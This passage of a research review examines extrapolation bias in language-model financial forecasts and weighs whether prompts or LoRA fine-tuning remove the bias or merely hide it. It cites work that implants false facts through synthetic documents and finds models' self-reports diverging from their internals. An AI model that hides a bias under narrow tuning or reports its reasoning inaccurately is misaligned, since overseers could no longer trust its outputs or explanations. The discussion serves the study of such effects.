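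Models with the same base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data were not the main source of the biases. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap completely. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

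One study concluded that biases mainly originate in pretraining. Its comparison of models grouped by base and by instruction data supports this, but the groups were far from distinct. On average, two models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer in their biases than two models with different bases, and the figure for instruction data was about 4 percent. Some biases also varied by chance, from near zero with one random seed to much stronger with another.

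The two studies by Itzhak and his coauthors could both be right, although they seem to disagree. In the later study, the base models also showed almost no bias on the three measures for which the paper compares them with their original tuned versions. After tuning, the certainty effect was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5, and most models kept the direction associated with their base even when tuned on the other model's instruction data. Pretraining may therefore determine which biases a model is prone to, while tuning makes them appear.

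This still doesn't show that models absorb biases from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training data, and any of these could explain why models with the same base resemble each other. The main experiment trained models only on examples of good answers, not on human ratings, so it cannot show whether ratings strengthen a bias. It also didn't include forecasts, and extrapolation could have a different origin from the certainty effect.

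### Forecasts before and after post-training

The closest comparison for forecasting is in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models forecast 16, 90 and 210 periods ahead for 100 series that grow and then crash, generated with a standard epidemic model, and for 100 control series that follow a straight line.

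At 210 periods, post-training and greater size each made forecasts of the crash series worse, and the two effects compounded. Post-training made the error at least ten times as large for 41 percent of the crash series with the smaller model and for 63 percent with the larger one. It had no clear effect on forecasts of the straight-line series.

This is consistent with post-training making the models extrapolate more, because a forecaster who expects the growth to continue will be badly wrong after the crash. It also conflicts with the idea that larger models generally have more rational expectations. But the error measure, CRPS, penalises any mismatch between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, so a model that became overconfident and gave too narrow a range would also score worse. Comparing the middle of each forecast with the outcome would show whether the tuned models expected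 the growth to continue. Even then, extrapolation would be a bias only if the early part of the series contained enough information to predict the crash.

Other evidence concerns only accuracy. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) tested how accurately base and tuned Llama 3 models continue numerical solutions of physics equations. Tuning reduced accuracy in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models but not in the 8-billion-parameter model. These series follow exact rules with no random shocks, so a model that responds strongly to the latest values may be following the rule correctly rather than overreacting.

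Post-training can also improve forecasts when developers train for that purpose. In *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned to revise a statistical model's forecasts using written information. It trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Its average error on unfamiliar kinds of data fell from 1.63 to 0.75 on a normalised scale. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of forecasts on this data that the model left unchanged, from 23 to 17 percent. More frequent revision does not by itself show overreaction, but "post-training" covers very different kinds of training, and their effects on forecasts may differ too.

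OLMO3-7B would be a good model for testing forecasts at each stage of training, because Ai2 publishes its intermediate versions. If perceived persistence on pure noise were already 0.4 in the base model, post-training could not have created the bias. If it rose only after training on human ratings, the evidence that the bias comes from the raters would be much stronger.

None of the studies above tested whether raters or reward models prefer extrapolative forecasts. Researchers could show raters pairs of answers about the same stock, written in the same style, in which one forecast continues the recent trend and the other does not. They could then score the same pairs with a reward model. The pairs would need to include stocks that had recently fallen, because raters who just like good news would always prefer the higher forecast, while raters who extrapolate would prefer the lower one after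 a fall.

### Models released in 2026

Most of the evidence on size and generation comes from models released before 2026. The evidence on newer models is only indirect, such as the finding that they overpredict how much households revise their expectations.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) offers a more promising setting, in which six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast the progress of AI training runs. Each model sees the early part of a run's learning curve and a description of the run. The study compares the models with statistical methods and with a no-change forecast. In a typical run, the error falls quickly at first and then levels off, so a forecaster who continued the early decline would expect too much improvement. Regressing both the models' forecasts and the actual outcomes on the latest change in each curve would show whether current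 models extrapolate more than the data warrant.

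## Correcting the bias by instruction and by fine-tuning

A chatbot user can try to correct its forecasts only by changing the prompt, while someone with the model's parameters can also fine-tune it. In the published experiments, the best prompts cut the loading on the latest return by 30 to 40 percent, but no prompt removed it. Fine-tuning changed Qwen3-32B's forecasts much more, but it also introduced errors that the main results do not show.

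### Instructions for GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues added instructions to the prompt for GPT-4o to predict the direction of the S&P 500. Three were single sentences telling the model to think step by step, to analyse the data and choose a suitable model, or to consider and avoid human biases.

In another version, the researchers asked GPT-4o to reflect on Greenwood and Shleifer's findings and write a new prompt based on them. The prompt explained that investors often expect recent returns to continue and that these expectations are usually poor predictors. It then told the model to consider whether the latest returns were likely to reverse or persist.

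The next table shows GPT-4o's loadings with each instruction. The last column adds up the loadings on all 12 months.

| Instruction | Latest month | Month before | Sum of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.17 | 5.38 | 40.2 |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 6.41 | 37.2 |
| Choose a suitable model | 7.61 | 6.58 | 37.6 |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 5.27 | 32.7 |
| Summary of research on extrapolation | 6.21 | 4.43 | 30.7 |

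The research summary worked best, reducing the loading on the latest month by 32 percent and the sum by 24 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that general instructions have little effect and that a prompt has to address the specific bias.

The summed loadings suggest a slightly different conclusion. Telling GPT-4o to choose a suitable model lowered the loading on the latest month, but mostly by moving weight to the month before. The general warning about human biases did little to reduce the loading on the latest month, but it reduced the sum by 19 percent, nearly as much as the research summary did. With the warning, GPT-4o gave less weight to older returns but still reacted strongly to the newest one.

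Lower loadings may not mean better forecasts. The summary included a hint that returns might reverse, and GPT-4o may have followed it without using the data any better. Chen and colleagues' simulated markets would be a good test, because in some of them a good month does predict more good months. If a prompt lowered the loadings in those markets too, it would merely be making GPT-4o's forecasts more cautious, since better use of the data would lower them only where returns do not persist.

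The instructions did even less to reduce GPT-4o's optimism. Without an instruction, its forecasts for individual stocks were 0.61 percentage points a month above the average return in the prompt. With one, the gap ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 points and was largest when the prompt told GPT-4o to choose a suitable model. Chen and colleagues also asked for the probabilities of different ranges of returns instead of a single forecast. Earlier research by Hartzmark and Sussman found that this makes people less optimistic, but GPT-4o still gave gains too high a probability.

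### Telling models to be rational

Bini and colleagues tested a shorter instruction on the twelve models that answered their psychology questions. In one sentence, they told each model to think of itself as a rational investor who makes decisions using expected utility. The share of rational answers to the ten belief questions rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, an increase that was significant only at the 10 percent level.

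The share of human-like answers to these questions fell by only 0.7 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from answers that had been neither rational nor typical of people. On the six preference questions, rational answers rose by about 4 points and human-like answers fell by about the same amount. The instruction suits those questions better, because expected utility is a theory of choosing between gambles and does not explain why small samples are unreliable.

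Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. This reduced rational answers to the preference questions by 3.9 points but had no clear effect on the belief questions. The role evidently did not lead the models to add the errors of judgement that retail investors are known for.

Adding more guidance to the rational role did not make the models more rational. On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues combined the role with a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. The share of rational answers was about 10 percentage points lower than with the role alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They then replaced the procedure with a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell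 by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20.

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information overwhelmed the models. But a research summary helped GPT-4o forecast the market, so a summary's content probably matters too. The summary of prospect theory described at length what people choose and ended with one sentence telling the model not to do the same. A long description of human choices in the prompt may make a language model more likely to make those choices. Chen and colleagues' prompt described the error briefly and told the model what to consider instead.

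The rational role also made models 11 points more likely to label their reasoning on the preference questions as analytical, and more likely to report high confidence. When Bini and colleagues controlled for both, the effect of the role on the answers disappeared, and they infer that the role works by changing confidence and reasoning. This is doubtful because the template in their published example prompt asks for the choice first and the confidence and type of reasoning afterwards. A model writes its answer in order, so a label written after the choice cannot have influenced it.

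These results come from psychology questions, so they don't show whether the rational role would improve forecasts of a series.

### A role and a warning for Qwen

Gao and colleagues tried a similar role on forecasts by starting the prompt for Qwen3-32B with "You are a sophisticated rational investor." In a separate test, they used an opening paragraph to define extrapolation bias as giving too much weight to the latest data and too little to longer patterns, base rates and the possibility of a reversal, and to tell the model to avoid the bias.

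| Measure | No instruction | Rational role | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| b on artificial series, ρ = 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 |
| b on artificial series, ρ = 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 |
| b on artificial series, ρ = 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 |
| Loading on the latest monthly stock return | 0.394 | 0.430 | 0.234 |
| Loading on the month before | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.070 |
| Rise in actual return per unit of forecast | −0.074 | −0.068 | −0.098 |

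The role made almost no difference for artificial series and slightly increased extrapolation for stocks. The warning worked better. When a stock's latest return was ten percentage points higher, Qwen's forecast was 2.3 points higher with the warning, compared with 3.9 points higher without it.

The warning may have helped as much on pure noise (ρ = 0) as on more persistent artificial series, although judged by b it seems to have helped least on noise. If a model halves all its forecasts of a noise series, the forecasts become better but b stays the same, because b depends only on how the new and old forecasts vary relative to each other.

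The last row of the table shows that the warning did not make Qwen better at telling good stocks from bad ones. Stocks with higher forecasts still tended to have lower returns, and the coefficient became more negative. This is what one would expect if Qwen made much the same mistake on a smaller scale, because a smaller difference in forecasts would correspond to the same difference in returns.

A one-paragraph prompt cut the loading on the latest return by 41 percent, so framing clearly matters. Gao and colleagues nonetheless take the prompts' limited success as a sign that the bias lies in the model's parameters and not in how the task is framed. They tried only two prompts, and neither included the most useful fact for Qwen, that one month's return contains almost no information about the next. They also did not ask in either prompt for the next value of the artificial series instead of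 the change, which would have shown whether the form of the question was part of the problem.

### Prompts for traders

In Ouyang and Sui's simulated share market, bubbles were significantly smaller when prompts were designed to suppress particular biases, and larger when prompts were designed to strengthen the same biases. Both kinds of prompt gave the traders extra instructions, so the added text alone cannot explain why bubbles shrank.

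Smaller bubbles do not prove that the traders' forecasts improved. Some traders had bought overpriced shares to resell them, and a prompt that discouraged this would shrink a bubble even if every forecast stayed the same.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use such prompts as "cognitive guardrails" for AI traders. This would be hard to enforce because a firm expecting to profit from riding a bubble would have a reason to remove the prompt. The firm could also make its model more prone to bubbles, since Saxena and colleagues found that encouraging non-linear extrapolation affects whether bubbles form.

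### How Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and desired answers. Gao and colleagues paired their earlier forecasting prompts with the forecasts they wanted Qwen to give, once for artificial series and once for stock returns.

For an artificial series, the target is the best possible forecast, which follows from the true ρ. The prompt asks for changes, so if the latest value is 20 and the best forecast is 10, the target is −10. The prompt does not state ρ, so the model has to learn to estimate persistence from the 40 values it is given.

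Nobody knows the best forecast for a stock, so Gao and colleagues used its actual return the following month instead. Any one of these returns is mostly luck, but luck tends to average out over many examples. If stocks that have just risen sharply do slightly worse than others the next month, a model can learn this from thousands of cases.

They divided the data into three parts: training data to adjust the model's parameters, validation data to decide when to stop, and test data to measure the result. The artificial series in each part were different random draws. For stocks, the training data covered 2001 to 2011, the validation data 2012 to 2015 and the test data 2016 to 2024. They stopped training once performance on the validation data no longer improved, because a model trained for longer may start to memorise accidental features of its examples.

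Adjusting all 32 billion parameters would have been expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction alongside them. Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by large tables of parameters called matrices. LoRA adds a second term to this multiplication:

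h = W₀x + BAx

Here W₀ is the original matrix, A and B are two much smaller ones, and h is the result. Suppose x and h each contain 5,000 numbers, so W₀ has 25 million entries. If A reduces x to 16 numbers and B turns those back into a list of 5,000, then A and B have 80,000 entries each, which together is less than 1 percent of the number in W₀.

B starts as all zeros, so BAx is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B. Afterwards, the developer can add BA to W₀ to get a single matrix of the original size, so the tuned model runs as fast as the untuned one. Gao and colleagues applied these corrections in Qwen's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt.

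### One-step forecasts of artificial series

After fine-tuning, b was close to zero at every level of persistence, and none of the six estimates was statistically significant. The next table also shows how much the one-step forecasts varied. Their correct standard deviation is ρ times that of the series.

| True ρ | b, untuned | b, tuned | Correct standard deviation of forecasts | Untuned | Tuned |
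|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.027 | no fixed value | 164.3 | 157.1 |

The standard deviations are better evidence of improvement than b, which random errors can make negative. On pure noise, where every forecast should be zero, most of the tuned model's forecasts were very close to zero. At higher values of ρ, its forecasts also varied by about the right amount, so the model had not simply learned to always answer zero.

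These figures also put an upper limit on the tuned model's overreaction to the latest value. Perceived persistence is the correlation between the forecast and the latest value, multiplied by the forecast's standard deviation and divided by the latest value's. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and the noise series has a standard deviation of about 20, so the tuned model's perceived persistence at ρ = 0 was at most about 0.2, compared with 0.45 for people in the original experiment.

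All six values of b are still slightly negative after fine-tuning. Their weighted average is about −0.04, which is 2.5 standard errors below zero if the six samples are independent. This suggests that b is not exactly zero, but small random errors in the forecasts would be enough to explain it, even if no overreaction remains.

The test series were new to Qwen, but they came from the same six processes as the training series, all with a mean of zero. Qwen may therefore have learned that these series return to zero, without learning how to estimate a mean. Adding 50 to every value in the test series would check this. Qwen's forecasts would rise by 50 if it had learned to estimate the mean, but it would forecast a large fall if it had learned only that the series return to zero.

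### What b missed

Qwen also forecast two periods ahead, and these forecasts remained poor. Their average should be close to zero for every series in the next table.

| True ρ | Correct standard deviation | Untuned | Tuned | Average forecast, untuned | Average forecast, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
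| 0.6 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning made the two-step forecasts less scattered but moved their average further from zero. On pure noise, half of the tuned forecasts were above 10. In every row, the tuned model's two-step forecasts varied more than its one-step forecasts. A rational forecaster's two-step forecasts would vary less, because the latest value contains less information about the more distant future.

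The coefficient b uses these two-step forecasts, since the revision is the new one-step forecast minus the old two-step forecast of the same outcome. It can nevertheless be close to zero when the old forecast is bad. Call the new forecast F and the old one G. When ρ = 0, the outcome is unrelated to either of them. If F and G are also unrelated to each other, then

b = −var(F) / (var(F) + var(G))

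where var means variance, the square of the standard deviation. For the tuned model this gives −16/(16 + 146), or −0.10, which is close to the published value of −0.073.

Errors in the old forecast increase only the denominator of this fraction, so they move b towards zero. If the tuned model's two-step forecasts had been much worse, with a standard deviation of 40, b would have been about −0.01, and the model would have seemed almost perfectly rational. Most of each revision would then have corrected a bad old forecast, and such corrections do not lead to errors in the new one.

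The regression slope also doesn't reflect the average of 6, because it depends only on how the forecasts vary around their averages. On pure noise, the tuned model typically forecast about 6 for two periods ahead and lowered that forecast to about 0 one period later. A rational forecaster would not keep making a predictable revision.

Fine-tuning still improved the two-step forecasts overall, but much less than the one-step forecasts. On pure noise, the typical distance from zero (the root mean square) fell from 21.4 to 13.5 for two-step forecasts and from 18.9 to 4.0 for one-step forecasts.

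The way Gao and colleagues chose the final model may have contributed to the problem. They describe selecting the version that reduced bias the most on the validation data. If they measured this reduction by b, a version with poor two-step forecasts could have scored well. Measuring the distance between each forecast and its target at both horizons would have avoided this.

### Forecasts of stock returns

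The model fine-tuned on stock returns stopped extrapolating and predicted reversals instead. The next table compares its forecasts with those of the untuned model and with the forecasts that actual returns justified.

| Measure | Untuned | Tuned | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on the latest month | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Loading on the second latest month | 0.111 | −0.062 | −0.020 |
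| Loading on the third latest month | 0.035 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
| Average monthly forecast | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Rise in actual return per unit of forecast | −0.074 | 0.136 | 1 |

Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the model's loading on the latest month and the correct value by 84 percent, but it overshot. When a stock's latest return was ten percentage points higher, the tuned model's forecast was 1.2 points lower, while the return it was forecasting was only about 0.5 points lower. The difference between the two loadings is 2.8 times the standard error of the loading for actual returns, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

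Gao and colleagues conclude that the model learned the weak tendency of stock returns to reverse, but the tendency it learned seems to be two and a half times as strong as the one in the test period. This is also a bias, though it is much smaller than the original and closer to the gambler's fallacy than to extrapolation. Returns may have reversed more strongly in the training years, which included the 2008 financial crisis. Calculating the loadings of actual returns for those years would show whether the model learned an old pattern correctly or exaggerated it.

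### Why the average forecast rose

The untuned model's average return forecast was right, at 1.1 percent a month. Fine-tuning was supposed to make the forecasts more rational, but it made them far too optimistic. The tuned model's average forecast was 2.9 percent a month, or about 41 percent a year, compared with 14 percent for the actual returns.

The way the model writes its answers could explain this. Suppose a stock has a 58 percent chance of gaining 6 percent and a 42 percent chance of losing 6 percent. Standard fine-tuning teaches the model how likely each answer is, and at a temperature of zero the model writes the most likely token at each step. Because a gain is more likely than a loss, the model leaves out the minus sign and must then complete a positive number. It forecasts a typical gain of 6 percent, when the correct forecast is the average of the gains and losses, about 1 percent.

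The published forecasts fit this explanation. A quarter of the untuned model's forecasts were losses of 2 percent or more, while three-quarters of the tuned model's forecasts were gains of 1 percent or more. Researchers could test the explanation by drawing many answers to each prompt at a higher temperature and averaging them. If the explanation is right, the average should fall to about 1 percent. The problem would affect artificial series less, because their training targets were already averages without random variation.

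### How useful were the tuned forecasts?

The clearest gain from fine-tuning was that higher forecasts went with higher returns, so an investor choosing between stocks would have done better with the tuned model. Before fine-tuning, a stock with a forecast one percentage point higher tended to return 0.07 points less. Afterwards, it tended to return 0.14 points more, a statistically significant relationship at 2.3 standard errors from zero.

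The tuned model still greatly exaggerated the differences between stocks. When its forecasts for two stocks differed by one point, their returns differed by about a seventh of a point on average. The forecasts explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in returns, although no forecast based on past returns alone could have explained much more.

Even the positive relationship may be partly an effect of the method. Gao and colleagues measured each company against its own average, which creates a slight reversal and so favours a model that predicts reversals. When they repeated the prompt experiments without this adjustment, the relationship between forecasts and returns shrank by more than half, from −0.068 to −0.029 with the rational role and from −0.098 to −0.039 with the warning. A rough calculation from the tuned model's loadings suggests that the adjustment accounts for about 0.04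 of its 0.136. The remainder would be about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance.

Some of the remaining errors would be easy to correct without more training. A developer could use the validation years to estimate how much too high the average forecast is and how much the model exaggerates differences between stocks, then adjust later forecasts accordingly. They could also usefully compare the tuned model with an ordinary regression fitted to the same past returns from 2001 to 2011. If the regression performed as well, fine-tuning would be worthwhile only for forecasts that also depend on information a simple regression cannot use, such as the text of news reports.

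## Whether fine-tuning removes the bias or hides it

Fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B's one-step forecasts of artificial series close to the rational benchmark and replaced extrapolation from stock returns with a mild expectation of reversals. In both cases, the test prompts looked like the training prompts. A company that built an investment adviser on the tuned model would also give it news, charts and customers' questions, and would probably train it further for other purposes.

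Fine-tuning has hidden the bias if the model still forecasts in the old way on ordinary inputs unlike the training examples, or if it returns to doing so after slight further training. Ordinary inputs exclude requests for an extrapolative forecast, since any model that understands extrapolation can produce one. A model might meet only the second condition, forecasting rationally from every kind of input but going back to extrapolating after fifty new training examples. That would matter to a developer but not to someone who used the model unchanged.

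### Two readings of the same result

Gao and colleagues describe the correction as a learned change in how the model processes past returns. Their evidence is that the correction holds on new random series and on later years of stock returns. Chen and colleagues, who did not fine-tune a model, are more doubtful. They argue that a model's parameters contain patterns from all its training text, some rational and some biased, and that fine-tuning can influence the output but can hardly eliminate the effect of these patterns.

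Testing on new data in the same format can't show whether fine-tuning removed the bias or hid it. Every test prompt contained either 40 values from one of the six processes used in training or 12 monthly returns of a large American company. A model could do well on these prompts because it had learned a better way of forecasting, or because it had learned to recognise such prompts and treat them differently from everything else.

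Gao and colleagues see it as an advantage that LoRA changes how the model forecasts without affecting its other abilities. But the narrower the change, the more likely the model is to keep extrapolating in tasks outside the training data, such as recommending a fund.

The published loadings rule out one simple way of hiding the bias, in which the tuned model still computes its old forecast but reverses and shrinks it just before answering. That would change every loading by the same factor. The loading on the latest month went from 0.394 to −0.120, a factor of about −0.3, but the factors for the second and third latest months were about −0.6 and −1.1, so the model must have learned a more complex adjustment.

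### What subtracting the correction proves

LoRA leaves the original parameters untouched, so anyone who has kept the small matrices A and B can subtract the correction BA and restore the old forecasts, apart from rounding error. This doesn't show that the bias remained in the fine-tuned model. A developer who retrains every parameter can also restore the old forecasts by loading a saved copy of the original model, and that isn't evidence of how the new model works.

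Suppose, for example, that a forecaster's only parameter is the weight it puts on the latest return. The weight starts at 0.394, and training adds a correction of −0.514. The new weight is −0.120, so the forecast now falls after a rise. Subtracting the correction would restore the extrapolation, but no input can make the forecaster extrapolate while the correction is in place.

A language model is different because its correction can affect some inputs and miss others. Suppose, as before, that A reduces x, a layer's list of 5,000 numbers for a token, to 16 numbers. A then responds to only 16 directions in a 5,000-dimensional space, so BAx is zero for any x with no component in those directions. The algebra allows training to pick out directions peculiar to lists of monthly returns, in which case the layer would process a news story almost as it did before fine-tuning. It also allows training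 to pick out something more general, such as the size of the latest change, in which case the correction would affect the news story too.

LoRA can produce broad changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The tuned model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. It usually stuck to the false facts even when a prompt warned that it had just been trained on something false. Probes of its internal activity often failed to distinguish these facts from genuine knowledge.

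The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems, but it correctly called the law false when asked to find errors in a text. If fine-tuning only hid a forecasting bias, the model would behave in much the same way, following its new training on one kind of task and its old knowledge on another.

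Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the false facts spread so widely. For artificial series, Gao and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples, all in one format. A fact about cakes is very different from how a model weights numbers, but the comparison suggests that the narrow training data are a better reason than the use of LoRA to doubt that fine-tuning removed the bias.

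### Tests that would decide

No one seems to have published any of the following tests on a debiased forecaster. Researchers have tried several of the same inputs on untuned models, as the last column shows.

| Test | If the bias is gone | If it is hidden | Results for untuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the next value instead of the change | Forecast stays near the benchmark | Forecast moves back towards the latest value | Large models nearly rational one step ahead, smaller ones overreacted |
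| Show a price chart | Chart forecasts lose their upward tilt after gains | Chart forecasts stay as they were before tuning | GPT-4o extrapolated |
| Describe past returns in a news story | Little response to the latest return | Forecast rises with the latest return | GPT-3.5 more optimistic after market gains |
| Ask for a decision to buy or sell | Recent gains do not make buying more likely | Recent gains make buying more likely | Mixed, from amounts invested |
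| Assign the role of a retail investor | Extrapolation confined to the role | Extrapolation also appears with neutral roles | Only psychology questions |
| Train a little further | Extrapolation returns no faster than a new habit forms | Extrapolation returns much faster | None found |
| Measure and alter internal activity | No trace of the old forecast affects the answer | Disabling a few components revives the old forecast | None found for extrapolation |

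The easiest test is to ask a model tuned to predict changes for the next value instead. After a value of 20 in a series of pure noise around 0, the correct change is −20 and the correct next value is 0. A tuned model that answers 0 has learned to forecast, while one that answers 10 has reverted to its original bias. A third possible answer, −20, would mean that the model had only learned what number to write after such a list.

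The chart test would require a different model, because Qwen3-32B can't read images. Researchers could fine-tune a model that can read charts, using only lists of numbers, and compare its chart forecasts before and after tuning. Comparing its chart forecasts with its numerical ones would be misleading, because GPT-4o's loading on the latest week was already much lower with charts.

For the news test, researchers could write a short story about an invented company and vary only last month's return, since the model might otherwise respond to other details, such as good news about profits. The slope of the forecasts on that return would be directly comparable with Qwen's old loading of 0.394.

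A buy-or-sell question could reveal a bias that numerical forecasts conceal. For example, a model might forecast equal returns for two stocks and still choose last month's winner. Similarly, *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai et al., 2025) found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show implicit bias.

The retail-investor role is the weakest of these tests. If the tuned model extrapolates in that role, it may just be imitating a retail investor well. The result would count against the correction only if the model also extrapolated in roles that imply nothing about beliefs, such as a bank's customer assistant.

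Without a comparison, a tuned model's quick relearning of extrapolation is weak evidence that the bias was only hidden, because repeating the latest trend is an easy rule for any model to learn. The ideal comparison would be a version of Qwen that had never extrapolated, but that would be hard to produce. A practical substitute would be to teach the tuned model an equally simple rule that it never followed, such as using the return from three months ago as its forecast. If the model relearned extrapolation in 50 training steps but needed 500 to learn the new rule, fine-tuning had probably hidden the bias rather than removed it.

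### Does fine-tuning overwrite earlier abilities?

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early answer in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models to count a given letter, such as "a", in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

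In many models, fine-tuning seems to have made only a small addition to an existing ability, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a". A higher learning rate changed the underlying ability in some cases, so wrappers are not inevitable.

They also tested relearning, using the kind of comparison that the forecasting test needs. They took models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen twists in pretraining. The next table compares the control with a model from one version of the fine-tuning, chosen because both started at 12 percent.

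| Steps of retraining | Stories with a twist, after fine-tuning against twists | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, both models wrote equally few twists, so no one could have told from their behaviour that the fine-tuned model would relearn much faster at first.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in prompts, and they internally represented old and new expressions of the same thing as equivalent. This ability faded only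 after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by the difference between a steady push and random ones. Their training method moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. After t steps, a parameter that always moves the same way has travelled about ηt, while one that moves back and forth at random has travelled only about η√t. To travel a distance d therefore takes

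steady push: d/η steps

random pushes: (d/η)² steps

Fine-tuning steadily pushes the output towards the new data, but on this account it erodes unused abilities only by random drift. A learning rate ten times lower would therefore delay the change in output tenfold and the loss of the underlying ability a hundredfold. The timing of both changes fitted this scaling at three learning rates.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with real languages. They trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French long before step 100. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before about step 100, but relearned it much more slowly if they waited longer. Results for larger models are less clear. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on code-formatting habits, the two stages separated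 only in some cases.

These results suggest that the tuned Qwen3-32B would relearn extrapolation quickly. Gao and colleagues stopped training when the validation results stopped improving, which probably left little time for random drift. LoRA may also help preserve old abilities. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, made old abilities disappear sooner, while a pull towards the original parameters preserved them. In LoRA, weight decay pulls the model towards its original parameters because it shrinks A and B.

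The results are weaker evidence about how the tuned model forecasts from ordinary inputs. A model that still understands French may never write it unprompted, and a rational forecaster can work out what a trend-chaser would predict. In addition, the fine-tuning in the grammar experiment only narrowed what the model wrote, whereas Gao and colleagues taught Qwen different answers to the same question.

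### How far other corrections have spread

The evidence from other biases is mixed. *Debias It Yourself*, the most encouraging of three relevant studies from 2026, reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to counter gender bias also reduced social biases that the training had not covered. All five methods drawn from psychology had this effect, though to different degrees.

By contrast, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) found little sign that a model trained to criticise other models' judgements applied what it had learned to new biases. Its training covered four biases, including a preference for longer answers.

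Both studies tested whether correcting one bias also corrects another, which is harder than correcting the same bias in a new format. The closest match to the forecasting question is an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a model trained against several biases on one dataset correctly answered 44.3 percent of anchoring questions from another dataset, compared with 37.7 percent for the untuned model. The correction carried over, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. If a forecasting correction weakened this much in a new format, the bias would be partly removed and partly hidden.

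### Looking inside the model

To find out whether the tuned model still uses the forecast the untuned model would have made, a researcher would have to alter the internal activity that carries that forecast and see whether the tuned model's answer changed. Finding the old forecast in the activity would not be enough. Past returns account for about 63 percent of the variation in the untuned model's forecasts, after removing company and month averages, and the tuned model sees the same returns. A simple formula could therefore reconstruct much of the old forecast from the activity of almost any model that had read the prompt.

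Researchers also cannot rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT which economic topics mattered to its forecasts, and compared the answers with the topics that influenced its internal calculations. The two agreed only partly, and for four variables, including the three-month Treasury bill rate, they were not significantly correlated.

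Training could also change what a model discloses about its reasoning without changing its behavior. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem, at least in the trained format, because they trained Qwen on the forecasts themselves, and the forecasts changed.

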